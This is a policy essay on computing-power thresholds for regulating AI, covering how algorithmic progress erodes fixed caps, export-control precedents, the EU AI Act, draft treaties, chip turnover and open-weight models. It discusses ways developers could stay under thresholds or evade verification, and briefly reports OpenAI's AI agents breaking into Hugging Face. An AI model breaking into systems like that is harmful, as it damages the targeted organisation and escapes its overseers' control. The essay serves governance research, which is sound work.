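Regulators can publish a series of stages in advance or revise a requirement whenever new evidence appears. Published stages let manufacturers plan, and how well manufacturers perform now doesn't affect the requirements they face later. But negotiators have to guess how fast technology will improve, and the International Maritime Organization guessed too low for container ships.

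Unscheduled revision makes better use of new information. But it encourages firms to hide what they can do, and it makes investment riskier because the requirement may change soon after they have paid to meet it. It also needs a new agreement each time, which is a serious weakness in bodies that decide by consensus.

Tightening a standard in small steps gives firms less reason to rush to beat the deadline. Suppose a new requirement adds $10 million to the cost of a ship, and laying a keel early costs the shipyard $3 million per year. If the whole requirement takes effect on one date, laying keels up to three years early saves money. If it takes effect in five yearly steps of $2 million, each year early costs $3 million and avoids only $2 million. The drawback is that the first ships face a much milder requirement than they would under a single step.

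Published dates can slip too. Norway tightened its nitrogen-oxide limits for ships in its world heritage fjords in stages, to give the industry time to adapt. It later delayed them for cargo ships, according to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Amendments to the regulations on environmental safety for ships*.

A schedule can leave room for new information without leaving everything open to change if it specifies who can change a date, on what grounds and by how much. The IMO's sulphur clause did this, and refiners and shipowners knew the final date more than three years ahead.

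## Computing-power thresholds: fixed numbers in a moving field

The IMO could set stages of its ship standards years ahead because ship design improves slowly enough for a rough guess to last. Training compute, the number of operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model, is much harder to regulate with a fixed number because AI changes faster, and the number becomes too high in some respects and too low in others.

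### How one number drifts both ways

Computing gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much training performance each year as it did the year before. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP that costs $6 million today would cost about $2.7 million in three years.

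The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also estimates that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer now training models with 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^25 in about 17 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models.

Meanwhile, algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given capability with less compute, so the same number protects less. Suppose methods improve r-fold a year, which means that each year a given capability takes 1/r of the compute it took the year before. After t years, a developer who stays at a cap of 10^25 FLOP can build a model that would once have taken

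r^t × 10^25 FLOP

Over three years, that is 27 times as much if r is 3, and 216 times as much if r is 6. To give the same protection as at the start, the cap would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in the first case and 4.6 × 10^22 in the second.

New aircraft become about 1% more efficient each year, or 3% over the three years between meetings of ICAO's environment committee. At that pace, a 27-fold improvement would take about 330 years. If a review is missed, an aircraft limit is still nearly as strict as before, but a compute cap may no longer prevent what it was meant to prevent.

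No single number can correct both kinds of drift. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise roughly as fast as they scale up, while one meant to hold capability constant has to fall as methods improve. If compute grows fivefold a year and r is 3, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 15 after one year and 3,375 after three.

### How fast methods improve

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others estimated in 2024, using data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central estimate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under three each year, and many policy papers use three.

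Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then looked at families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Within a family, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.718). The leading models improved by 0.297 points a year more than their extra compute could explain. Dividing one by the other gives the rate of progress:

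r = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the first figure, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only three model families, all in Meta's Llama series. Individually, the families give rates of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, published a higher estimate the same month. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach a given capability fell. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. The author expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

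This "catch-up" rate matters more for a cap, because a cap has to stop anyone from using less computing power to reproduce a capability that somebody has already reached. But the rate probably overstates progress. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data. The commenter still thought threefold was too low.

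*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The published estimates it reviews have error bars running from 1.1 to 300. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to provide a long series of data.

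Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low-end estimate of about 1.6-fold progress a year when model size and the amount of data stay the same. The table shows how different rates of progress would affect a cap of 10^25 FLOP over three years.

| Improvement per year | Compute that 10^25 FLOP replaces after three years | Cap that would keep the original protection |
|---|---|---|
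| 1.6-fold | 4 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 27 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 216 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 20-fold | 8,000 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

A cap on computing power might slow the algorithmic progress that makes it outdated. Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a few changes account for most of the past gains, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. These changes help more at larger scale, so part of the measured progress came from applying them to larger training runs. Gains that do not depend on scale amounted to only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 9% a year. If those were the only gains possible under a cap that stopped training runs from growing, the cap would go out of date much more slowly than the table suggests.

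The experiments probably give an incomplete picture, because they stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend to runs 100,000 times larger. They also leave out better training data, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for most of the recent gains. Epoch notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. A threefold yearly improvement under a cap therefore seems a reasonable working figure, but the evidence does not rule out a much lower or higher one.

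### Capability that the number leaves out

A model can also become more capable after its main training. "Reasoning" models use more computation on each question, working through many steps before they answer. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25 by using a hundred times as many operations per answer. Its developer would stay far below a cap of 10^25 FLOP. The extra cost might be too high for a free chatbot, but a government with a few important questions could pay it.

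According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing laws with compute thresholds attach no duties to computation at run time. The paper cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways a developer can reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold, such as using more computation at run time, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding a model that has already been trained.

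Further training of an existing model can take little compute. *Thomson* (2026) describes a project that adapted two frontier models and counted about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger one, less than a twentieth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute.

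These methods differ in how much they threaten a cap. Distillation and further training depend on a strong model that already exists, so a cap that prevented larger models would limit what others could copy, though existing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would remain available. Using a lot of computation at run time may need large clusters of chips, and Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that authorities might already be monitoring those.

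### Export controls on fast computers

Governments have negotiated computing-power thresholds before, as part of export controls. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated these controls through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has a wider membership. Members agree by consensus on a list of goods to control, and each applies the list through its own laws. The arrangement is not a binding treaty, and it governs the sale of machines rather than their use, but it is the closest precedent for a negotiated standard on computing power.

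The limits were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They worked as trigger thresholds, because an exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above them. In January 1996 the United States raised its limits and sorted countries into four tiers (GAO 1998). Tier 3 included countries that might pose a security risk, such as China and Russia, and tier 4 included those to which exports were essentially banned. The table shows some of the limits for tier 3.

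| Announced or revised | Tier 3 limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years. If AI training methods improve threefold a year, they cover the same distance in three.

The government's main reason was that faster machines had become ordinary products. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cited "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". The rule for the January 2001 increase, President Clinton's sixth revision, gave much the same reason.

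According to GAO's summary, a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart found that important national security uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and that controlling slower machines would be expensive, increasingly ineffective and a burden on industry. By that reasoning, a useful limit had to be high enough to enforce and low enough to cover those uses. As ordinary machines become faster, the lowest enforceable limit rises, and it can pass the level at which those uses begin.

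US law slowed the revisions. Under a November 1997 act, the President had to report to Congress before raising certain limits and then wait 180 days, later reduced to 60. *High Performance Computers* (2002) notes that this waiting period delayed the full effect of the August 2000 increases until the next fiscal year. By then the government had a much larger increase ready.

The international limit rose even later. The United States announced a limit of 190,000 MTOPS for tier 3 in January 2002, and Wassenaar's members raised their own control level from 28,000 to the same figure that December. The United States then took another year to adopt the Wassenaar change, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Members agreed on another increase in December 2009, but the President's report on it did not reach Congress until February 2011, according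 to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

These delays left the rule too broad. Between November 1997 and August 1999, officials approved 4,092 fast computers for export to sensitive countries, 1,924 of them to China. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* found that only 141 (3.4%) required a licence, a sign that the buyer might have military connections. Raising the limit quickly reduced the paperwork. After the 1996 revision, computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls*.

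The rule was also becoming easier to get around. By the end of 2000, when the limit stood at 28,000 MTOPS, buyers could link uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached 70,000. Government experts and industry representatives agreed, GAO reported, that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure. Raising the limit to 70,000 would have recognised what buyers could already do without restoring control. GAO later also criticised the increase to 190,000, because the government had justified it mainly by the wide availability of such computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis.

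Changing the measure took longer than changing the threshold. Wassenaar's members agreed on a new formula in December 2005, five years after GAO's criticism, and the United States adopted it in April 2006 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006)). The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, is expressed in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. According to GAO, the President told Congress that it was more accurate, easier to calculate, and better at distinguishing high-end machines from common ones.

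A cap on training compute would be politically harder to update than the export limits were. When reviews of those limits came late, they became too strict for computer manufacturers, a powerful industry that kept pressing governments to raise them. A training cap would have to be lowered to stay effective, and the companies it covers would have strong reason to oppose that. Late reviews would therefore leave the cap too lenient for everyone else.

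### Thresholds in current laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as testing them for serious risks and reporting incidents. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in this category, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

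Article 51 of the act requires the Commission to amend the number when necessary to keep up with advances in the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and which is much faster than passing a new law. But the article sets no date for a change, so the old number stays until the Commission acts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts this static threshold with the compute used for leading models, which has doubled about every six months. By mid-2026, two years after the EU adopted the act, 10^25 FLOP could achieve what took nine times as much compute at adoption if r is 3, or 36 times as much if r is 6.

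California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions every year and recommend any updates to the legislature, but the threshold changes only if the legislature acts. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency revise the threshold itself, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

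The number of models these laws will cover depends on how fast developers scale up. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). They expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. The forecast rests on assumptions about investment that could easily prove wrong.

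All these laws use trigger thresholds, so they drift much as the export rules do. If nobody revises the number, regulators will have to supervise many models that are no longer near the frontier. This wastes effort, but they can limit the waste by concentrating on the most capable models. The other kind of drift is harder to manage, because a developer whose model stays below the number may never have to report the model to the regulator. Each of these laws comes from a single legal system, so none is evidence of how states would behave in a negotiation.

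### What draft treaties propose

Researchers and campaigners have written several draft treaties with compute limits, but no government has adopted one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give numbers. The lowest limit would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the two highest would ban those above 10^27. This thousandfold difference equals three years of progress at tenfold a year, so even drafters who agreed on the danger could reasonably choose very different numbers.

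*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty with a trigger threshold and no fixed cap. Developers above the threshold would have to let auditors examine their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, states would have to make sure the developer paused its work.

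The treaty doesn't set a number, which keeps an outdated one out of the text but leaves the hardest decision for later. States that disagree about the threshold could continue the dispute through their institutes, which may not be independent of them.

Scholefield and colleagues also compare how often other proposals would review their thresholds. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states meet at least once a year. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, argue that revisions may be needed every couple of months. If r is 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a sixth in two months. A threshold loses the same share of its protective value, which is more than an aircraft limit loses in a three-year cycle.

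The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the compute used for leading open models of the time, partly to allow for better algorithms. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. The agreement would not try to withdraw these models, but it would ban further training of them that uses more than 10^23 FLOP.

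An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and any council member could veto a change. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Suppose the head of the technical body discovers a new training method and lowers the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The United States wants to keep the lower cap, but China does not. After 30 days the cap returns to 10^24, although the new method still exists. The emergency power allows the cap to be changed quickly, but the default still favours whichever member wants the weaker limit. The drafters could reverse the default, so that an emergency change stood unless both members rejected it. Both countries might then refuse to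 sign, because each would be giving an official the power to tighten the rules against its wishes.

The draft also tries to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research into more efficient training methods and allowing monitored training runs to use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues argue that if only compute were limited, better algorithms would keep improving capabilities. They are also concerned about sudden jumps. The transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. A yearly review could come too late for another innovation like it.

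Restricting research would be far more intrusive than restricting large training runs. The drafters think verification is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and inspectors could interview them. But research needs no large building or visible power supply, and Barnett accepts that a state could refuse inspectors access to classified programmes. If AI systems can eventually do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers will achieve much less.

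### Ways to keep the number current

Regulators could tie a threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That number would be manageable, and nobody would have to renegotiate the threshold. But regulators would need to know how much compute the largest run used, which the developer may prefer to keep secret.

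Indexing suits rules meant to cover the leading developers, but it makes little sense for a cap, because the cap would rise with the training runs it was supposed to limit. Indexed rules also stop covering models that fall behind the frontier. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, an indexed threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP will reach 1.25 × 10^27 after three years. A model just below that threshold would be outside the rules, even if it was far more capable than the models that had worried regulators at the start.

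A treaty could instead lower its cap automatically, for example to a third of the previous level each year. Tightening would then be the default, as it is with the dated stages for ships. Negotiators would have to guess r, but even a poor guess could be much better than none. If r is 6, a cap that falls threefold a year allows the equivalent of eight times the original compute after three years (216 / 27), whereas a fixed cap allows 216 times. If r is 1.6, the falling cap is about 6.6 times stricter than it needs to be after three years, and states could agree to relax the cap.

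The cap can keep falling only as long as states can enforce it. The MIRI draft would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored data centres. Such a cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. As methods improve, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to maintain the same protection. They would have to monitor single H100s after about two and a half years if r is 3, or about a year and a half if r is 6. Barnett notes that the approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. The lowest limit states could enforce would then be above the level at which the danger began, the same problem the export-control study identified for computers.

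Delegating revisions to a technical body avoids having to predict the rate of progress. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) approves of the AI Act's delegated acts, but points out that they leave open how an expert panel would choose a new threshold. The MIRI draft offers part of an answer. Its technical body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so it could directly measure any year-to-year increase in the capabilities of models trained with the same compute, rather than rely on developers' accounts of their progress.

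States could also combine regular expert reports with a two-thirds vote, as in the ozone treaty. That would remove the single-state veto, but the United States and China would have to accept that other states could outvote them on a technology both consider vital to their security. They might more easily accept an automatic reduction in the threshold that a technical body could slow or speed up within agreed bounds. This would make tightening the default while limiting the body's power.

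### The case against compute thresholds

Some critics think training compute is a poor measure of danger, however often regulators update the threshold. Sara Hooker, the best-known critic, emphasises that the link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern and may not hold. A model's danger also depends on its data, its design and how people use it. If two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do, a threshold will burden some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

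Regulators also have trouble checking the number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify how much compute a developer used, or whether it disclosed every relevant training run. A developer could split its training between sites or report only the final stage. Export officials could at least inspect a computer before it was shipped, but regulators cannot tell from a finished model how much compute went into it.

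Defenders such as Heim and Koessler treat compute as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Tests of the models themselves then determine what happens next. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and large training runs need many specialised chips, which are easier to track than software. *Beyond Training* similarly considers thresholds useful for screening models at the training stage, but not for governing what happens afterwards.

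This defence is convincing for trigger thresholds, where a wrong number mainly means regulators examine too many models or too few. It is much weaker for a cap, because no later test corrects a wrong number. Scher and colleagues accept this weakness. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and by the time a test reveals a dangerous capability, the model already exists.

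## What is replaced in AI and what stays in use

A compute cap applies to training runs that start after it takes effect. Developers' existing chips and models remain available, just as old aircraft keep flying after a new standard begins. Airliners last 25 years or more, while chips become uneconomic much sooner. Developers can switch off models that run on their own servers, but a model whose parameters are public may never go out of use.

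### Chips turn over quickly

A rule could require every new AI chip to have a security feature, such as one that reports the chip's location. How quickly the rule would cover most of the world's computing power depends mainly on how fast computing power grows. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and chips last five years, the turnover formula puts 61% of capacity at less than a year old and 85% at less than two. For an aircraft fleet growing by 3.2% a year, the same formula puts 50% at less than ten years old. The assumed chip life has little effect on the result. The share of capacity under a year old would be 60% if chips lasted ten years and 64% if they lasted three.

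A simpler calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the stock at the end of that year was new.

By January 2026 the stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. This unit expresses the computing power of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. The table shows how a stock of 15 million would have changed if the rule had started then and every chip lasted five years. The third column assumes that deliveries stop growing on the day the rule begins.

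| Years since the start | Share covered, growth continues | Share covered, growth stops | Old capacity left (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 48% | 14.8 |
| 2 | 85% | 66% | 14.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 12.7 |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 9.1 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Even without further growth, the rule would cover two thirds of capacity after two years, because recent deliveries are so large compared with the older stock. A treaty that sharply cut chip production would slow the rise in coverage.

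The difference between new-type and in-production requirements also matters less for chips than for aircraft. Almost all the aircraft delivered since 2020 belong to types certified earlier, so a limit on new designs has applied to few of them. Nvidia now releases new chips every year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* notes that Nvidia's Blackwell generation largely displaced the H100 and H200 in 2025, and that one Blackwell chip, the B300, already made up most of the computing power the company sold. A rule for new chip designs would therefore cover most sales within a year or two of the first compliant design.

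### What the old chips could still do

If a small amount of computing power is enough for a dangerous use, the amount of capacity left uncovered matters, rather than the share covered. In the table, the rule covers 85% of capacity after two years, but 14.2 million of the original 15 million H100-equivalents are still running without the feature. That is about 140 times the computing power of the world's largest data centre in September 2024, which had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by Epoch AI's count.

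At the rate that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, 16,000 H100s could reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a week. Those chips would be about a thousandth of the January 2026 stock.

Old chips also become more useful over time, because better training methods let their owners do more with them, whereas an old aircraft's capacity to pollute does not grow in this way. After four years, 61% of the old stock of chips would be left. But if methods improved threefold a year, those remaining chips could do work that would have taken 49 times the original stock at the start (0.61 × 3^4).

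Delay therefore matters much more for chips than one would expect from their short service life. If states start a rule a year late, the exempt aircraft fleet is about 3% larger, while the exempt stock of chips is 2.5 times as large.

Most of this remainder is in countries whose governments could regulate it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Authorities there could require owners to register old chips or keep them in monitored data centres. Like the phase-out of noisy aircraft, such a rule would apply to equipment already in use.

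Chips that have already got past the authorities are harder to deal with. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that gap of roughly $3 billion would buy about 75,000 chips. If each was as powerful as an H100 and they were all in one place, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in less than two days.

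### The dispute over how long chips last

Investors have argued since 2025 about how long AI chips stay useful. Technology companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, so assuming a longer life makes each year's profit look higher. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, thinks large cloud companies replace their hardware every two to three years but spread the cost over four to six. He estimates that they will understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

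Nvidia replies that its customers assume four to six years because that is how long they use the chips, the National Law Review reports. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate. A Fortune article (2025) cites an even lower figure of one to two years, on the grounds that Nvidia's yearly releases make older chips obsolete. A month later Fortune (2025) reported that a note from the research firm Alpine Macro called fears about depreciation overstated.

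These estimates concern a chip's economic life, meaning how long it earns enough to justify running it. A chip can physically work for longer. *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate*, a teaching case from the Darden School of Business, asks students to consider a chip that works for ten years but becomes obsolete in two.

For a safety rule, what matters is how long chips physically last, because a government or criminal group with a particular aim may not care that newer chips use less electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that exact lifetimes are "a matter of controversy" but that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI mostly rents its chips under long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years.

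If Burry is right, the problem of old chips could get worse, because cloud companies would sell working chips cheaply after two or three years, and some would go to buyers that regulators know less about. Old passenger aircraft move to cargo airlines in much the same way.

### Models that a developer can switch off

Most leading models are hosted, meaning they run on servers the developer controls and customers reach them over the internet. The developer can change or withdraw a hosted model for everyone at once.

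Developers often withdraw hosted models. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and told outside developers in April that they would lose access to it in July. In August 2025, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but many users complained, and within days it restored the model for paying customers. So users may resist losing even a hosted model, and the developer can restore a model it has withdrawn because it keeps the parameters.

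These were commercial decisions. Old models take up chips that newer ones could use, so developers have their own reasons to retire them. None of the laws with compute thresholds sets a date by which an old model must go out of service.

The EU has powers to force the withdrawal of an AI system. Its 2026 amendments to the AI Act mention decisions by its AI Office to withdraw or recall a system from the market. Under Article 93 of the act, the European Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. But officials have to decide to act in each case, and if they don't, the model stays available for as long as its developer wants to run it.

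A stricter standard could still reach hosted models quickly, because a developer can add a filter or a new check on users without replacing the model. An airline that wants to quieten an old aircraft has to take it out of service and modify its engines. If states found their standard too weak, the main obstacle would be agreeing on a stricter one, which they could then apply to every hosted model within months.

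### Models that nobody can recall

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains how open-weight release affects safety. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. Once a model's parameters are public, the developer permanently loses these options, and users can remove the safeguards and pass copies on.

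In the turnover formula, an open-weight model has an unlimited life. Later rules can change what developers release next, but every copy made under the weak rule stays usable. This permanence also attracts legitimate users, because no provider can change or discontinue the model.

There are two partial remedies. A model needs chips to run, so controls on chips could limit large-scale use, much as the scarcity of CFCs pushed owners to replace leaking refrigerators. But many open-weight models are small enough for ordinary computers, and old chips without security features can run the larger ones. Authorities could also stop websites from distributing a model, which would make it harder to find but wouldn't delete existing copies.

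How much a release matters depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had lagged by an average of four months since January, using an index that combines many tests of capability. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyberattack skills. It gave models 70 short tasks and let them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model from seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months.

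Other estimates are slightly less favourable to open models. In October 2026 Epoch put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models. That finding is compatible with a lag of a few months, because the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large gains in April 2026. AISI warns that its results don't show whether open models will repeat those gains.

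On these estimates, a capability that first appears in a closed model becomes permanently available to everyone through open-weight models four to seven months later, unless developers decide not to release such models or states stop them. A body that met only every three years, like ICAO's environment committee, could easily find that an open-weight model had already passed the level it was meeting to discuss.

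Current rules may not apply to open-weight releases. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that officials review some closed models for cyber risk under a voluntary White House framework, but that the framework so far does not cover open models.

### Do old models become harmless?

An old model may matter less each year even if it stays available, because defenders can use better models to find and repair the weaknesses it could exploit. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards.

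Open models can also help defenders directly. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, says this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

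There is little sign so far of widespread harm. Polls by Epoch and Ipsos in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is short, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies.

The argument that old models lose importance is strongest for software, because a patch fixes the flaw for everyone who installs it. It is weaker where no fix exists. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its instructions would work just as well ten years later, unless countries had built up vaccines and monitoring. Further training can also make old open-weight models more capable than they were at release.

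### Grandfathering in the EU's AI Act

Article 111 of the AI Act governs models and systems that were on the market before the Act's rules applied. The EU amended the article in July 2026, when it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The table follows the amended text in *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Already on the market | Before | Must comply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
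| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark their output) | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, classified by their use | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | By 2 August 2030 |
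| Parts of certain large EU computer systems | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

The act's outright bans have no such exemption for older systems.

The exemption for general-purpose models ends after two years. The same applies to a modified version if both it and the original model were on the market before August 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*. The original law included the end date, so developers had no reason to think the exemption was permanent.

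But the duty is lighter for old models than for new ones. The law firm BCLP explains that the Commission's guidelines do not require developers to retrain an old model or make it "unlearn" data where this isn't possible. If information about the training data is missing, the developer must disclose and justify this, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The developer of an open-weight model can publish the missing documents, but this does not change the copies people have already downloaded.

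High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI used as a safety component in medical devices. For private users of these systems, the exemption has no end date. It used to cover systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The amended article ties the exemption to the date the high-risk duties begin, so postponing those duties by 16 or 24 months also extended the exemption to systems that companies bring to market in that time.

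The exemption also covers units that companies have not yet sold. Under the amending regulation, a company that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. This works like a new-type requirement for aircraft. The exemption gives companies a reason to avoid significant improvements, since these would bring the system under the full rules.

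Many AI systems will probably lose the exemption quickly. Companies update software often, and a system that relies on a hosted model has to change when the developer retires that model. Switching to a different model could well count as a significant change.

### The closest match to an aircraft fleet

AI built into long-lived equipment most resembles an aircraft fleet. A hospital may use a scanner for many years, and the scanner's software may run without any outside model. The manufacturer can also keep selling an exempt design. A weak requirement for such systems could last as long as the equipment does.

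Like aircraft, chips are durable, so a rule for new ones would spread as owners replaced the old, but this would take years instead of decades. Even if chip deliveries grew as slowly as the aircraft fleet, a five-year chip life would mean that every chip was covered within five years. The old chips still in use until then are the weak point, because a small fraction of them could be enough to train a dangerous model.

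A few companies control hosted models and can change them at any time. A weak standard for these models therefore does lasting harm mainly if a model causes irreversible damage, or someone steals its parameters, before states tighten the standard.

Waiting for turnover achieves nothing with open-weight models, because they stay in circulation for good once released. If a standard were tightened a year late, every model released in that year would remain available, so the standard has to be strict enough before the release it is meant to prevent.

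## Would standards for AI capabilities get stuck in the same way?

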